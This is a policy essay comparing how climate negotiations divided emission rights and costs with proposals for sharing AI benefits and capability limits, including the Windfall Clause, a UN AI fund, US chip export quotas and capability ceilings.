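If every person in the same three countries already had an equal right to emit, North would own 10 of the present 100 units, Middle 30 and South 60. North emits 50, so it would have to buy 40 units from South at $1 billion each. Before any country cut its emissions, North would be $40 billion worse off than in the first version of the example, and South would be $40 billion better off.

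Now the countries agree to halve both their emissions and their rights. North emits 25 units and owns 5, so it buys 20 from South for $20 billion, the same sum that South paid North in the first deal.

| Gain in $ billion a year | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| South pays North, measured from present emissions | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| South pays North, measured from equal rights | 45 | 15 | −10 |
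| North pays South, measured from equal rights | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| North pays South, measured from present emissions | −35 | 15 | 70 |

Each deal leaves everybody better off relative to its own baseline, and each divides the $50 billion gain in the same way. The emissions, the cost of the cuts and the damage avoided are also the same. Yet North is $40 billion richer under the first deal than under the second, a difference almost as large as the whole gain. The choice of baseline therefore settles most of what North and South stand to win or lose, before governments even start to bargain over the gain.

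The best argument for starting from present emissions is that they indicate what will happen if the talks fail, and North will compare the deal with that outcome when it decides whether to sign. This is a reasonable prediction, but it gives North no moral claim to the money, for much the same reasons that grandfathering is hard to defend.

Other countries can also change what happens if the talks fail. If Middle and South threatened tariffs that would cost North $20 billion a year, North would rather halve its emissions at a net cost of $15 billion, even without being paid to do so. The United States used the same tactic against a climate measure when it fought the shipping levy.

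## Why no single formula was agreed: calculations, surveys and experiments

The main division rules give very different answers for real countries. Under one, the United States still has about 30 years of emissions left, and under another it has a debt of more than 50 years' emissions. *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg et al., 2019) divides a world budget of 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2011 to 2100, which it takes to give a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. It divides the budget by grandfathering, by equal per-capita rights, by a mixture of the two, by equal cumulative emissions per head, by income, and by Greenhouse Development Rights.

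Most of these rules have settings that somebody has to choose:

| Rule | Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of grandfathering and equal rights | Weight on population | 30%, 50%, 70% |
| Equal cumulative emissions per head | First year counted | 1850, 1970, 1990 |
| Equal cumulative emissions per head | Yearly discount on past emissions | 1.6%, 2%, 2.8% |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | First year counted | 1850, 1970, 1990 |
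| Greenhouse Development Rights | Weight on past emissions rather than income | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| Ability to pay | Measure of income | Adjusted for local prices, or at market exchange rates |

The discount makes an old tonne count for less, on the grounds that early industry had less efficient technology and that some of the gas has since left the air. Brazil's 1997 formula did the opposite. The researchers who wrote the paper together came from many countries. They chose the default settings by filling in a questionnaire and taking the most popular answers, and they rarely reached a consensus.

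### Budgets for the United States, the EU, China and India

Under grandfathering, the United States receives about 160 billion tonnes. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, its budget is below minus 300 billion tonnes, and the EU and Japan also have negative budgets. Under equal cumulative emissions per head, the United States and Russia have negative budgets, and the EU and Japan receive roughly nothing. China and India together receive about half of the world budget under that formula, and more than 80 per cent under Greenhouse Development Rights.

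The figure of minus 300 billion tonnes is partly an artefact of how Van den Berg and colleagues extended the Greenhouse Development Rights index. They had values only up to 2030 and held them constant for the rest of the century, although poorer countries will probably catch up. When they instead let the rule change gradually after 2030 into one based on income, the American budget was about minus 150 billion tonnes, still a debt of nearly 30 years' emissions.

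China gets its largest budget under Greenhouse Development Rights and its smallest under ability to pay, although both rules take account of income. Greenhouse Development Rights also credits China for its low past emissions. Ability to pay uses average income over the whole century, and forecasters expected China's to keep rising well above the world average. A Chinese negotiator who accepted "capability" as a principle would therefore need to know which formula the other side had in mind.

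Changing one setting within a rule can also move a large amount of carbon:

| Change in budget, billion tonnes of CO2 | United States | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse Development Rights: count from 1990 instead of 1850 | +90 to +100 | +90 to +100 | −95 | −35 |
| Ability to pay: use market exchange rates instead of local prices | −35 | −48 | +35 | +40 |

The second change, using market exchange rates, makes India look poorer because a dollar buys more there than in the United States. India therefore has to cut less. The 40 billion tonnes it gains are almost as much as the whole world now emits in a year.

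A smaller world budget can widen the gap between countries' shares. With 1,000 billion tonnes to divide, Greenhouse Development Rights gives India 820 billion more than the United States. With 400 billion, enough to limit warming to 1.5°C at the same odds, the difference grows to 925 billion, more than twice the entire world budget.

Van den Berg and colleagues also calculated what each country would emit if the world made its cuts wherever they were cheapest. This gave the United States, the EU and Japan larger budgets than every rule except grandfathering did. A single world carbon price would therefore suit these countries unless they also paid other countries.

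In *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues (2025) updated the numbers and compared how much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the climate and society, decisions about the global strategy, and decisions about fairness. Decisions about fairness make a large difference to what countries may emit in the next few years, but the temperature limit and the treatment of gases other than CO2 matter more later in the century.

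If countries that cannot meet their fair share of emissions cuts at home paid for cuts abroad, they would send between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion to other countries in 2030. Even the lowest figure is well above the $300 billion a year that governments promised for 2035, and the highest is about 25 times that amount. No finance minister could agree to "a fair share" without knowing where in that range the bill would fall.

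### Who chooses the settings?

Researchers who calculate fair shares have accused one another of favouring rich countries. In *Cascading biases against poorer countries* (Kartha and Holz, 2018), a letter that the philosophers Henry Shue and Peter Singer also signed, the target was an article by Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues. That article had suggested that wealthier countries, such as EU members, had made more equitable pledges than poorer ones. The letter blamed the method, which it said was biased towards wealthy, high-emitting countries. (Robiou du Pont later criticised the practice of starting fair paths from present emissions, one of the ways in which such a bias can arise.)

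A later review covered sixteen studies of how to share the effort under the Paris Agreement. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, ten were presented as neutral or value-free but used a small set of ethical views that tended to favour wealthier countries. The reviewers objected in particular to grandfathering, which some studies treated as one of several equity principles, and to composite scores that combined contradictory principles.

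In the three-country example, with a cap of 50 units, averaging grandfathering, equal rights, historical responsibility and the income rule gives North about 16 units and South about 17. Without grandfathering, North gets about 13 and South nearly 20. The average therefore depends on which rules the researcher includes, even though giving them equal weight makes it look impartial. Robiou du Pont and colleagues call averaging a numerical compromise, which is not a view of what fairness requires.

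The critics are right that no such calculation can be neutral, including one that uses their own preferred settings. Before the 2015 Paris summit, civil society organisations debated the ethical choices and agreed on a range. Measured against that range, wealthier countries' pledges fell far short of their fair shares. Debating these choices openly is better than hiding them in a spreadsheet, but a government that dislikes the result can object that it took no part in the debate.

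International law might narrow the options. *National 'fair shares' in reducing greenhouse gas emissions* (Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) examined which of the justifications in 168 national pledges had support in legal principles. On this basis it excluded rules based on cost and on grandfathering, then used norms such as harm prevention and human rights to narrow the range further. This reasoning could persuade a judge, but it has less force in negotiations, where the same governments decide what goes into the next treaty.

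In 2026, Jagu Schippers and Lowing took an axiomatic approach, which means listing properties, or axioms, that any fair division should have and then proving which formulas have them. One such axiom could be that a country gains nothing by splitting in two on paper. Equal shares per country would fail, but shares based on population, present emissions or past emissions would all pass, so this axiom does not settle the main dispute. A stronger axiom could settle it, but a government that foresaw the result would reject the axiom.

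### The principles that governments defend

If governments choose rules by cost, each should support the one that would cost it least. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, tested this with a survey. In 2004 they wrote to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part. Respondents said how strongly they expected four parties to support each of four rules. The researchers separately used an economic model to estimate what each rule would cost each party in 2020.

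The table gives the percentage who expected high or very high support from three of the parties:

| Rule | EU | G77 and China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per head | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 51 | 29 | 61 |
| Costs in proportion to emissions | 78 | 61 | 41 |
| Costs in proportion to income | 56 | 66 | 30 |

For the EU, the order matches the estimated costs exactly. Among the four rules, those with higher costs also had lower expected support from the United States and Russia, but the researchers found no clear link for the G77 and China. The income rule was an exception for the United States, because respondents expected the country to support it least even though the model made it the cheapest. The model assumed that developing countries would grow quickly. American officials may have been thinking about their country's current share of world income,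 which would have made the rule much more expensive.

A weakness of this survey is that it recorded what respondents believed about governments' positions. Respondents who assumed governments follow their interests would have guessed positions that fit those interests, even if some governments were sincere. Their answers about motives suggest they did assume this, at least about others. Of EU respondents, 97 per cent said material self-interest was important for the G77 and China, and 52 per cent said so about the EU. Of respondents from the G77 and China, 75 per cent said so about their own side and 71 per cent about the EU.

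*Fairness in the climate negotiations* (Tørstad and Sælen, 2017) avoided the problem by counting references to three principles (responsibility for past harm, capability, and rights or needs) in documents that countries submitted over a three-year period before the Paris Agreement. *Fairness in the eyes of parties to the Paris Agreement*, a summary by the same two researchers published by Climate Strategies, reports that more than three-quarters of the references by Australia, Canada, the United States and Russia were to capability. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia referred mostly to responsibility.

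In these talks, capability meant that every country able to act should do so, including China and the Gulf states, while responsibility meant that the burden should fall on the countries that had industrialised first. This helps explain why rich countries appealed to capability and Saudi Arabia, which is also rich, did not.

Across more than 160 parties, the best predictor of a country's position was whether it was on the Annex I list, ahead of its past emissions and ability to pay. Tørstad and Sælen consider this compatible with self-interest, since countries off the list wanted to keep their exemption and countries on it wanted that exemption to end. But the result would look the same if the list had sorted countries into two camps in 1992 and each had repeated its arguments ever since, so we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

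Two years later, Sælen, Tørstad and two other researchers tested a narrower version of the self-interest claim, that countries support the principle that would give them the largest share of emissions. In *Fairness conceptions and self-determined mitigation ambition under the Paris Agreement* (2019), they found no evidence for this, and no link between the principles a country supported and the ambition of its pledge. Governments therefore do not seem to calculate their share under every formula and support the one that gives them the most. They may protect a simpler interest, such as staying off a list, or follow the position of their bloc.

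### What Americans and Chinese consider fair

Negotiators also have to answer to people at home. *A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey, conducted in late 2009, of 909 Americans, chosen to represent the population, and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities. Respondents imagined that the world had agreed to cut CO2 emissions by 60 per cent. They then made four choices, each between two options that combined a rule for dividing the costs among countries with a yearly cost to their own household.

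These choices reveal how much more a household would pay to have one rule instead of another. In the table, zero is the average of the four rules, and the amounts take account of lower prices in China:

| Rule for dividing the costs | Value to a US household | Value to a Chinese household |
|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | −$9 | +$141 |
| Equal right to emit | −$22 | −$78 |
| Income | +$9 | +$90 |
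| Present emissions | +$22 | −$154 |

The survey told respondents what each rule would mean for groups of countries. The group that included the United States and Canada would pay 42 per cent of world costs under a rule based on present emissions and 67 per cent under one based on past emissions. The group that included China would pay 40 per cent and 18 per cent. Chinese respondents ranked the four rules from least to most costly for China's group. Americans liked the two cheapest rules best, but they liked the equal right to emit least, even though the past-emissions rule would have cost their country more.

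The survey stated the household's own cost separately, so respondents did not save any money by choosing a rule that favoured their country. They seem to have cared how their country fared, or to have believed that the rule favouring it was right. Chinese respondents felt much more strongly than Americans. The gap between their most and least preferred rules was worth nearly $300 a year to them, about 2 per cent of household income, compared with $44 for Americans.

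Education did not reduce the bias. Americans with a university degree valued the present-emissions rule at $34, about twice as much as other Americans did. Carlsson and colleagues saw "some faint hope" in the income rule ranking second in both countries. By 2019 people in both countries were willing to pay more for climate action, according to *The Climate Decade* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2021), but that does not settle how to divide the cost.

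These answers could still reflect a real difference between American and Chinese ideas of fairness. Another experiment tested this by hiding the countries' names from 332 American students at Carnegie Mellon University and 292 Chinese students at Renmin University. Each student looked at a graph of two parties' incomes over 30 years and moved a slider until the division of a cost seemed fair.

Some students read about the United States and China sharing the cost of limiting climate change. Others read about "Country A" and "Country B", which had a different environmental problem, or about two neighbouring farmers. The incomes, growth rates and costs were the same in every version.

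| Fair share of the cost for China, or for Country B | American students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Countries named | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Countries disguised | 33.9% | 33.6% |

The two groups agreed almost perfectly when the countries' names were hidden, but each moved about 7 or 8 points in its own country's favour when the names were visible. Another 31 Carnegie Mellon students, who were not American citizens, saw the named version and gave China 33.2 per cent on average, close to the answers for the disguised countries. The answers were anonymous and nobody was negotiating, so the students had little reason to exaggerate for tactical advantage and probably believed what they said.

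The disguise also prevented students from taking past emissions into account, because they did not know which countries they were judging. The experiment therefore shows that Americans and Chinese agree about how to treat a rich, slow-growing party and a poor, fast-growing one, but not that they would agree on how much the past should count if they could consider it impartially.

### Evidence of support for sharing across borders

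Other surveys have found much more generosity. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a worldwide limit on emissions. Companies would buy permits, and the revenue would fund an equal basic income for every adult in the world. This is close to equal per-capita emission rights, except that the money goes to people instead of governments. The researchers told respondents that the plan would leave the typical person in their country worse off. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans still supported it. The researchers also used a technique that lets people conceal their individual answers, and found no sign that respondents were only trying to sound generous.

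This is hard to reconcile with the answers of the Americans who ranked the equal right to emit last in 2009. The way the question was asked probably explains part of the difference. Carlsson and colleagues made people choose between rules and showed them how each would treat their country. Fabre and colleagues asked people to say yes or no to one plan, which would also fight poverty and climate change. People can support such a plan and still prefer a cheaper one when they have the choice. In a real campaign, opponents would make sure voters heard about the cheaper one.

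The result weakens the claim that voters in rich countries would reject any large transfer. Governments that say their public would never accept equal rights may not have surveyed people on the question.

### Bias, moral disagreement and power

Governments could be deadlocked because people judge fairness in their own favour, often without noticing. Governments could also hold different moral views for reasons unrelated to their interests. Or they could largely agree on what is fair, but the powerful ones refuse to do it.

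The experiment with disguised countries is the best evidence for self-serving judgement, because moral differences between nations should have persisted when the names were changed. Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues found similar evidence in a game, unrelated to climate, that they played with climate negotiators. The negotiators disliked unequal outcomes, and the strength of that dislike did not differ significantly between regions. An older experiment by van Avermaet shows how people can favour themselves while following a respectable principle. People who had done twice as much work as a partner kept two-thirds of the pay, in proportion to the work, while those who had done half as much as their partner split the pay equally.

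People also disagree sincerely, but often with others in their own country. American Republicans valued the present-emissions rule at $39, while Democrats valued it at $17. Van den Berg and her co-authors disagreed about settings even though they were not negotiating a treaty. Such differences would make it hard to choose a formula even if there were no nations, but they do not explain why governments so often divide by whether their country is on a list of developed states.

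These surveys could not measure the effect of bargaining power, because no participant could walk out and leave the others with the damage. Evidence of that effect comes from the negotiations. Australia obtained a lenient Kyoto target by holding out, and the United States helped delay a shipping levy by threatening tariffs. Neither had to persuade anyone that its position was fair. Bargaining power also helps explain why a rule that two publics rank second has never become a treaty, since a government that can refuse to pay has little reason to accept its second choice.

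Bias and power require different remedies. Neutral calculations can correct a mistaken belief. Before Kyoto, for example, EU governments learned from them that most of their special circumstances hardly affected their fair share. But when Canada's high-emitting provinces were presented with the same kind of calculation, they used their power to refuse it.

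## The rules contained in AI proposals, for gains and for limits

Climate negotiators had several complete formulas to choose from, but most proposals for AI benefit sharing don't include one. They describe what rich countries or companies might share, such as money, computing power or access to models, but not how much each would give or receive. The Windfall Clause comes closest, with an exact rule for what companies pay but no rule for who receives the money.

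### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits they later earn. The amount depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of world output:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
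| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax bands. In the proposal's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion. The total is $488 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit.

The promise is cheap as long as nobody knows which company will succeed. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits, and they discount future costs at 10 per cent a year. The promise would cost that company about $650 million in present value, 60 per cent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. At the same discount rate, a company with an even chance of success would be giving up more than $32 billion. The companies most likely to owe the money therefore have the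 least reason to sign, and their reluctance should grow as it becomes clearer which companies will succeed.

World output is now around $120 trillion, so a company would start to owe money once its yearly profit passed $120 billion. A few technology companies already earn that much, but a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $0.8 billion.

Under the function, one giant company would also owe far more than several large ones with the same total earnings. If five companies earned $1 trillion each in 2060, instead of one earning $5 trillion, each would owe about $7 billion. Together they would owe $37 billion, less than a tenth of what the single company would owe, though the world's shareholders would gain just as much. A company could exploit this by splitting itself up, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that signatories would find loopholes.

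The money is meant to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to people harmed by AI. O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes it to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and to keep developers comfortable with signing, but they leave the question of how to distribute it to later research. They see being able to send money across borders as a main advantage over taxation. However, they also list job retraining as a suitable use, and a company could spend the whole sum retraining workers in its own country.

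### The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI

*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, proposes a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund is meant "to put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country has a minimum of computing power, data, skills and usable models. A floor gives poor countries a weaker claim than a share of the gains would, because a country that has reached the minimum has no claim to more, however large the gains elsewhere become.

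The report describes five tiers of readiness for AI. Countries in the lowest tier, which have unreliable electricity and internet connections and very few experts, would receive money first. The aim is to move a group of them up one tier in two to four years. By the UN's count, 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from other recent funding announcements. The tiers are defined by descriptions rather than numerical thresholds, so governments could dispute which one they belong to.

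Governments and foundations would contribute voluntarily, "based on their capacity to contribute". This follows the capability principle but has no index, so it doesn't set any particular country's contribution. The report also suggests that large technology platforms voluntarily donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. To raise $3 billion, the participating platforms would need transactions worth $6 trillion at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one.

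After submitting the report, Guterres told governments that he would soon begin consultations on the fund, according to the United Nations text of his speech. In February 2026 he set the target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he promised to present recommendations soon (Global Issues, *Guterres*). In late November allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as his proposal and mentioned no pledges. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

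Even if donors paid the full $3 billion, it would be about 0.3 per cent of what companies spend on AI in a year. Wendy Hall, a member of the UN advisory body that recommended a fund in 2024, warned at the time that delay would repeat the mistakes of climate policy, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*. The climate funds give reason to worry about voluntary contributions, but they at least had pledges.

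Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 similarly proposed that governments, businesses and foundations provide every country with a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This proposal also sets a floor for access to computing power, and again nobody has decided how to divide the cost among the contributors.

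### Proposals that leave the shares open

Before anyone can set shares, they have to decide what to share. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three options:

- The resources needed to develop AI, such as chips, data and skilled people.
- Access to finished AI systems, for example through free applications or models that anyone can download.
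- Money, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

Each option suits different recipients. A country without reliable electricity can do little with chips. Money is the most flexible, but a country that receives only money still depends on foreign systems. According to the online summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, access may be the easiest to arrange, although somebody has to prevent misuse. Sharing development resources could spread dangerous technology and slow progress at the frontier.

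The donor's motive also influences who benefits. A donor that wants to reduce poverty will favour the poorest countries. If the United States instead shared AI to win allies or to keep countries from relying on China, it would favour states whose loyalty is in doubt. Dennis and colleagues discuss both motives and acknowledge that somebody still has to work out who is responsible for what.

In December 2025, a group convened at Oxford published a broader plan, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). It has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The group calls for a fair distribution, but the pillars do not define fair shares. The third pillar may also conflict with the second, since the most useful models may be among the most dangerous.

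A companion article, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), makes more practical suggestions. India could offer other countries computing credits and models that work in many languages. Companies could pool patents and vary their licensing terms between countries, as drug makers have done to widen access to medicines. If poorer countries paid less for a licence, prices would follow a capability rule without any government having to make a transfer.

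Two members of the Oxford group had earlier listed the principles behind sharing deals as an open question. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) find little encouragement in earlier schemes. For example, countries that supply genetic material for medical research usually don't receive the resulting products, despite several agreements that promise them a share of the benefits.

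### The moral case for universal benefit

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, published in July 2026 by the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, makes the most detailed moral case for sharing. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. It contrasts the Chamberlen family of London, who kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

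Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, which all support a claim to some benefit but point towards different shares:

| Ground of the claim | Shares it would favour |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Enough to meet everyone's basic needs, and nothing beyond that |
| The duty to do good | Most to the places where it helps most |
| The luck of being born in a rich or poor country | More to people born in poor countries |
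| Knowledge built up by all of humanity | Something for every contributor, and more for large contributors |
| Unfair rules in the world economy | More to people whom those rules have held back |

The fourth argument is the most awkward for a supporter of equal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that AI companies depend on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research, miners of rare earths and data from the public internet. But if contribution creates a claim to the benefits, the engineers and investors who built the systems can say they contributed more than a fisher on a remote island. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may deserve more than others and that people will disagree about whether to divide the gains evenly. They reject only the view that inventors may keep all the benefit.

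Their conclusion therefore rules out very little. They say that everyone is owed "something significant", but a company that offers a free chatbot worldwide could claim it has already provided that. They answer that people must be able to use a benefit for it to count, so the chatbot would not count for the third of humanity that is still offline. But this, too, sets only a minimum. They call their claim "mechanism agnostic", meaning that markets, gifts, new institutions or redistribution could all satisfy it. This makes the principle easier to accept, for much the same reason that governments could accept common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in 1992.

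### CBDR in AI talks

Some people have suggested borrowing CBDR itself. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, names the climate convention, with its equal participation and CBDR, and the World Trade Organization's negotiating system as models that could help governments overcome their disagreements about AI. According to the report, this approach should foster consensus. The climate talks only partly support that expectation, because governments agreed on the wording of CBDR and then spent three decades disputing what it required.

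CBDR would also raise the question of where China belongs. Dennis and colleagues name China and the United States as the two main frontier states in AI, so a list based on present capability would give China some of the heaviest duties, whereas it is exempt from the heaviest duties under the climate convention. China could still argue for lighter ones because of its income per person.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* makes a similar point without the climate terminology. Drawing on climate change and other cases, it argues that sharing responsibility for AI safety must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and their governments.

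Governments could have taken up the principle at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to allAfrica, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. None assigns different duties to different countries, and the article does not mention CBDR.

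During the preparations in January, the G77 and China had stressed developing countries' lack of infrastructure, connectivity and skills. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reports that the bloc wanted the talks to help countries develop AI inclusively and to remain mainly a matter for governments. These requests resemble the bloc's long-standing demands for climate finance and technology, but they are not based on a historical debt.

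The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the COP31 climate conference in November, borrows the least demanding language in climate policy. Governments, companies and others who sign it promise to use AI for climate action and to run it sustainably, "in accordance with national circumstances". The phrase resembles the one that the United States and China added to CBDR in 2014, but here it qualifies voluntary promises that create no new obligations.

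### Dividing a gain of 1,000

Suppose that AI adds 1,000 units a year to the combined income of North, Middle and South. North has 80 per cent of the three countries' AI capacity, meaning chips, models and skilled people, while Middle has 18 per cent and South 2. The climate rules then give these shares:

| Rule | North | Middle | South | Average gain in North compared with South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
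| Present AI capacity | 800 | 180 | 20 | 240 times |
| Income | 600 | 280 | 120 | 30 times |
| Halfway between capacity and population | 450 | 240 | 310 | 9 times |
| Equal per head | 100 | 300 | 600 | The same |

Sharing AI gains by present capacity is grandfathering. It is also roughly what would happen without any agreement if the gains went to the technology's owners, though users gain too, so real shares would be somewhat more even. Grandfathered emission rights would give the average person in North 15 times as much as the average person in South. For AI gains the ratio is 240, because AI capacity is much more concentrated than emissions.

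Sharing by income raises every country's income by the same percentage and leaves their relative positions unchanged. This reverses the capability principle, which would have to favour poor countries when applied to gains. One version of such a rule, which researchers have used for emissions, allocates shares in proportion to population divided by income per head. It gives North 5 units, Middle 96 and South 899.

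The halfway row is the midpoint of contraction and convergence. The convergence date made no difference to Middle for emissions, but Middle has 30 per cent of the people and only 18 per cent of AI capacity, so with AI it gains from early convergence, as South does.

A modest levy would redistribute less than equal shares but could still help South a great deal. If each country paid a tenth of its gain into a fund, close to the average rate in the Windfall Clause's example, the fund would collect 80 units from North, 18 from Middle and 2 from South. Distributing these 100 units by population would leave North with 730, Middle with 192 and South with 78. South's gain would almost quadruple, while North would lose less than 9 per cent of its gain.

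The result depends as much on who receives the money as on the size of the levy. If the fund distributed the same 100 units by present capacity, every country would get its own money back. A contribution function like the Windfall Clause's therefore does not by itself determine whether South will benefit.

### American chip quotas

Governments and companies also have to divide the right to build powerful AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "positive redistribution" for measures that ensure particular countries have computing power, and "negative redistribution" for measures that restrict it. The United States, which controls the export of most advanced chips, briefly adopted a worldwide scheme of negative redistribution.

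In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted the world into three groups:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy American AI chips without a national limit.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none.
- Most of the remaining countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, each had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027.

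A country in the last group could double its quota by signing an agreement with the American government. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota, and approved companies could buy more. American companies that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group.

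Political alignment determined how each group was treated, and the leading country exempted itself. Within the last group, every country got an equal share, a rule that no major climate proposal has used. Malta had the same basic quota as India, so it could import about 2,600 times as many chips per person. Equal shares per country also reward a state for splitting in two. The quotas were simple to state, but it is hard to think of a principle of fairness that would justify them.

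European Union officials objected that the rule divided their single market because it set a national limit for companies in Poland but not for those in Germany. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

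The American government then made separate deals. In November 2025 the department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The following month President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the American government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Such a charge is a levy on AI that goes to the country with the most capacity.

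The episode differs from the climate cases because the United States did not need anyone's consent to impose the quotas. When one state imposes an allocation alone, its next president can withdraw it, and these quotas lasted only four months. Their opponents included American chip makers as well as foreign governments.

### Whom would a common ceiling favour?

Limits on AI capability could take the form of a freeze or a common ceiling. A freeze would leave every developer with what it already has, which is grandfathering. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a strict example, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement on chips modelled on that treaty. A common ceiling would set the same maximum for every developer, and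 at first it would restrain only the leaders.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of common ceilings. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each ceiling only after showing adequate safeguards. A ceiling looks generous to followers because they have more room to improve. If the best models in North, Middle and South score 100, 80 and 30 on some test, and the ceiling is 110, North can improve by 10 points, Middle by 30 and South by 80.

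However, it limits how capable a model is, not how many copies of it people run. Suppose all three countries reach 110 points. North still has 40 times as much computing capacity as South, so it can run 40 times as many copies. If the gains follow capacity, the countries again receive 800, 180 and 20. A ceiling on capability could make AI safer without changing how the gains are divided.

The condition for passing a ceiling could also favour the leaders, because proving that a system is safe takes specialists and expensive tests, which the richest laboratories can best afford. If these laboratories pass first and keep their methods private, followers have to repeat the work before they may advance. The gap might close if the leaders publish their methods, since a follower could then copy the proof along with the technique.

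How much each laboratory has to give up also depends on how ability is measured. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a ceiling on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

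Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on perplexity would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and reward and can make it more capable without improving its text predictions. A laboratory that relied on reinforcement learning could continue after one that relied mainly on better prediction had reached the limit.

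At Kyoto, governments proposed indicators that suited their own economies. AI laboratories could likewise propose measures of capability that favor them, even if they all want a limit. Measuring computing power instead would still favor some laboratories. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. A fixed limit on calculations would therefore restrain a laboratory with poor algorithms more than one with good ones.

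Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. According to allAfrica, AI models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If laboratories measured the ceiling only on English text, they would have to stop at a point that suited English speakers, even though a model could still be unreliable for much of the South's population.

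Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, impossible to verify or unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A laboratory that pauses alone loses its lead to competitors. Those in the lead therefore have a reason to want others to accept the same limit, and followers have a reason to ask for something in return for accepting it.

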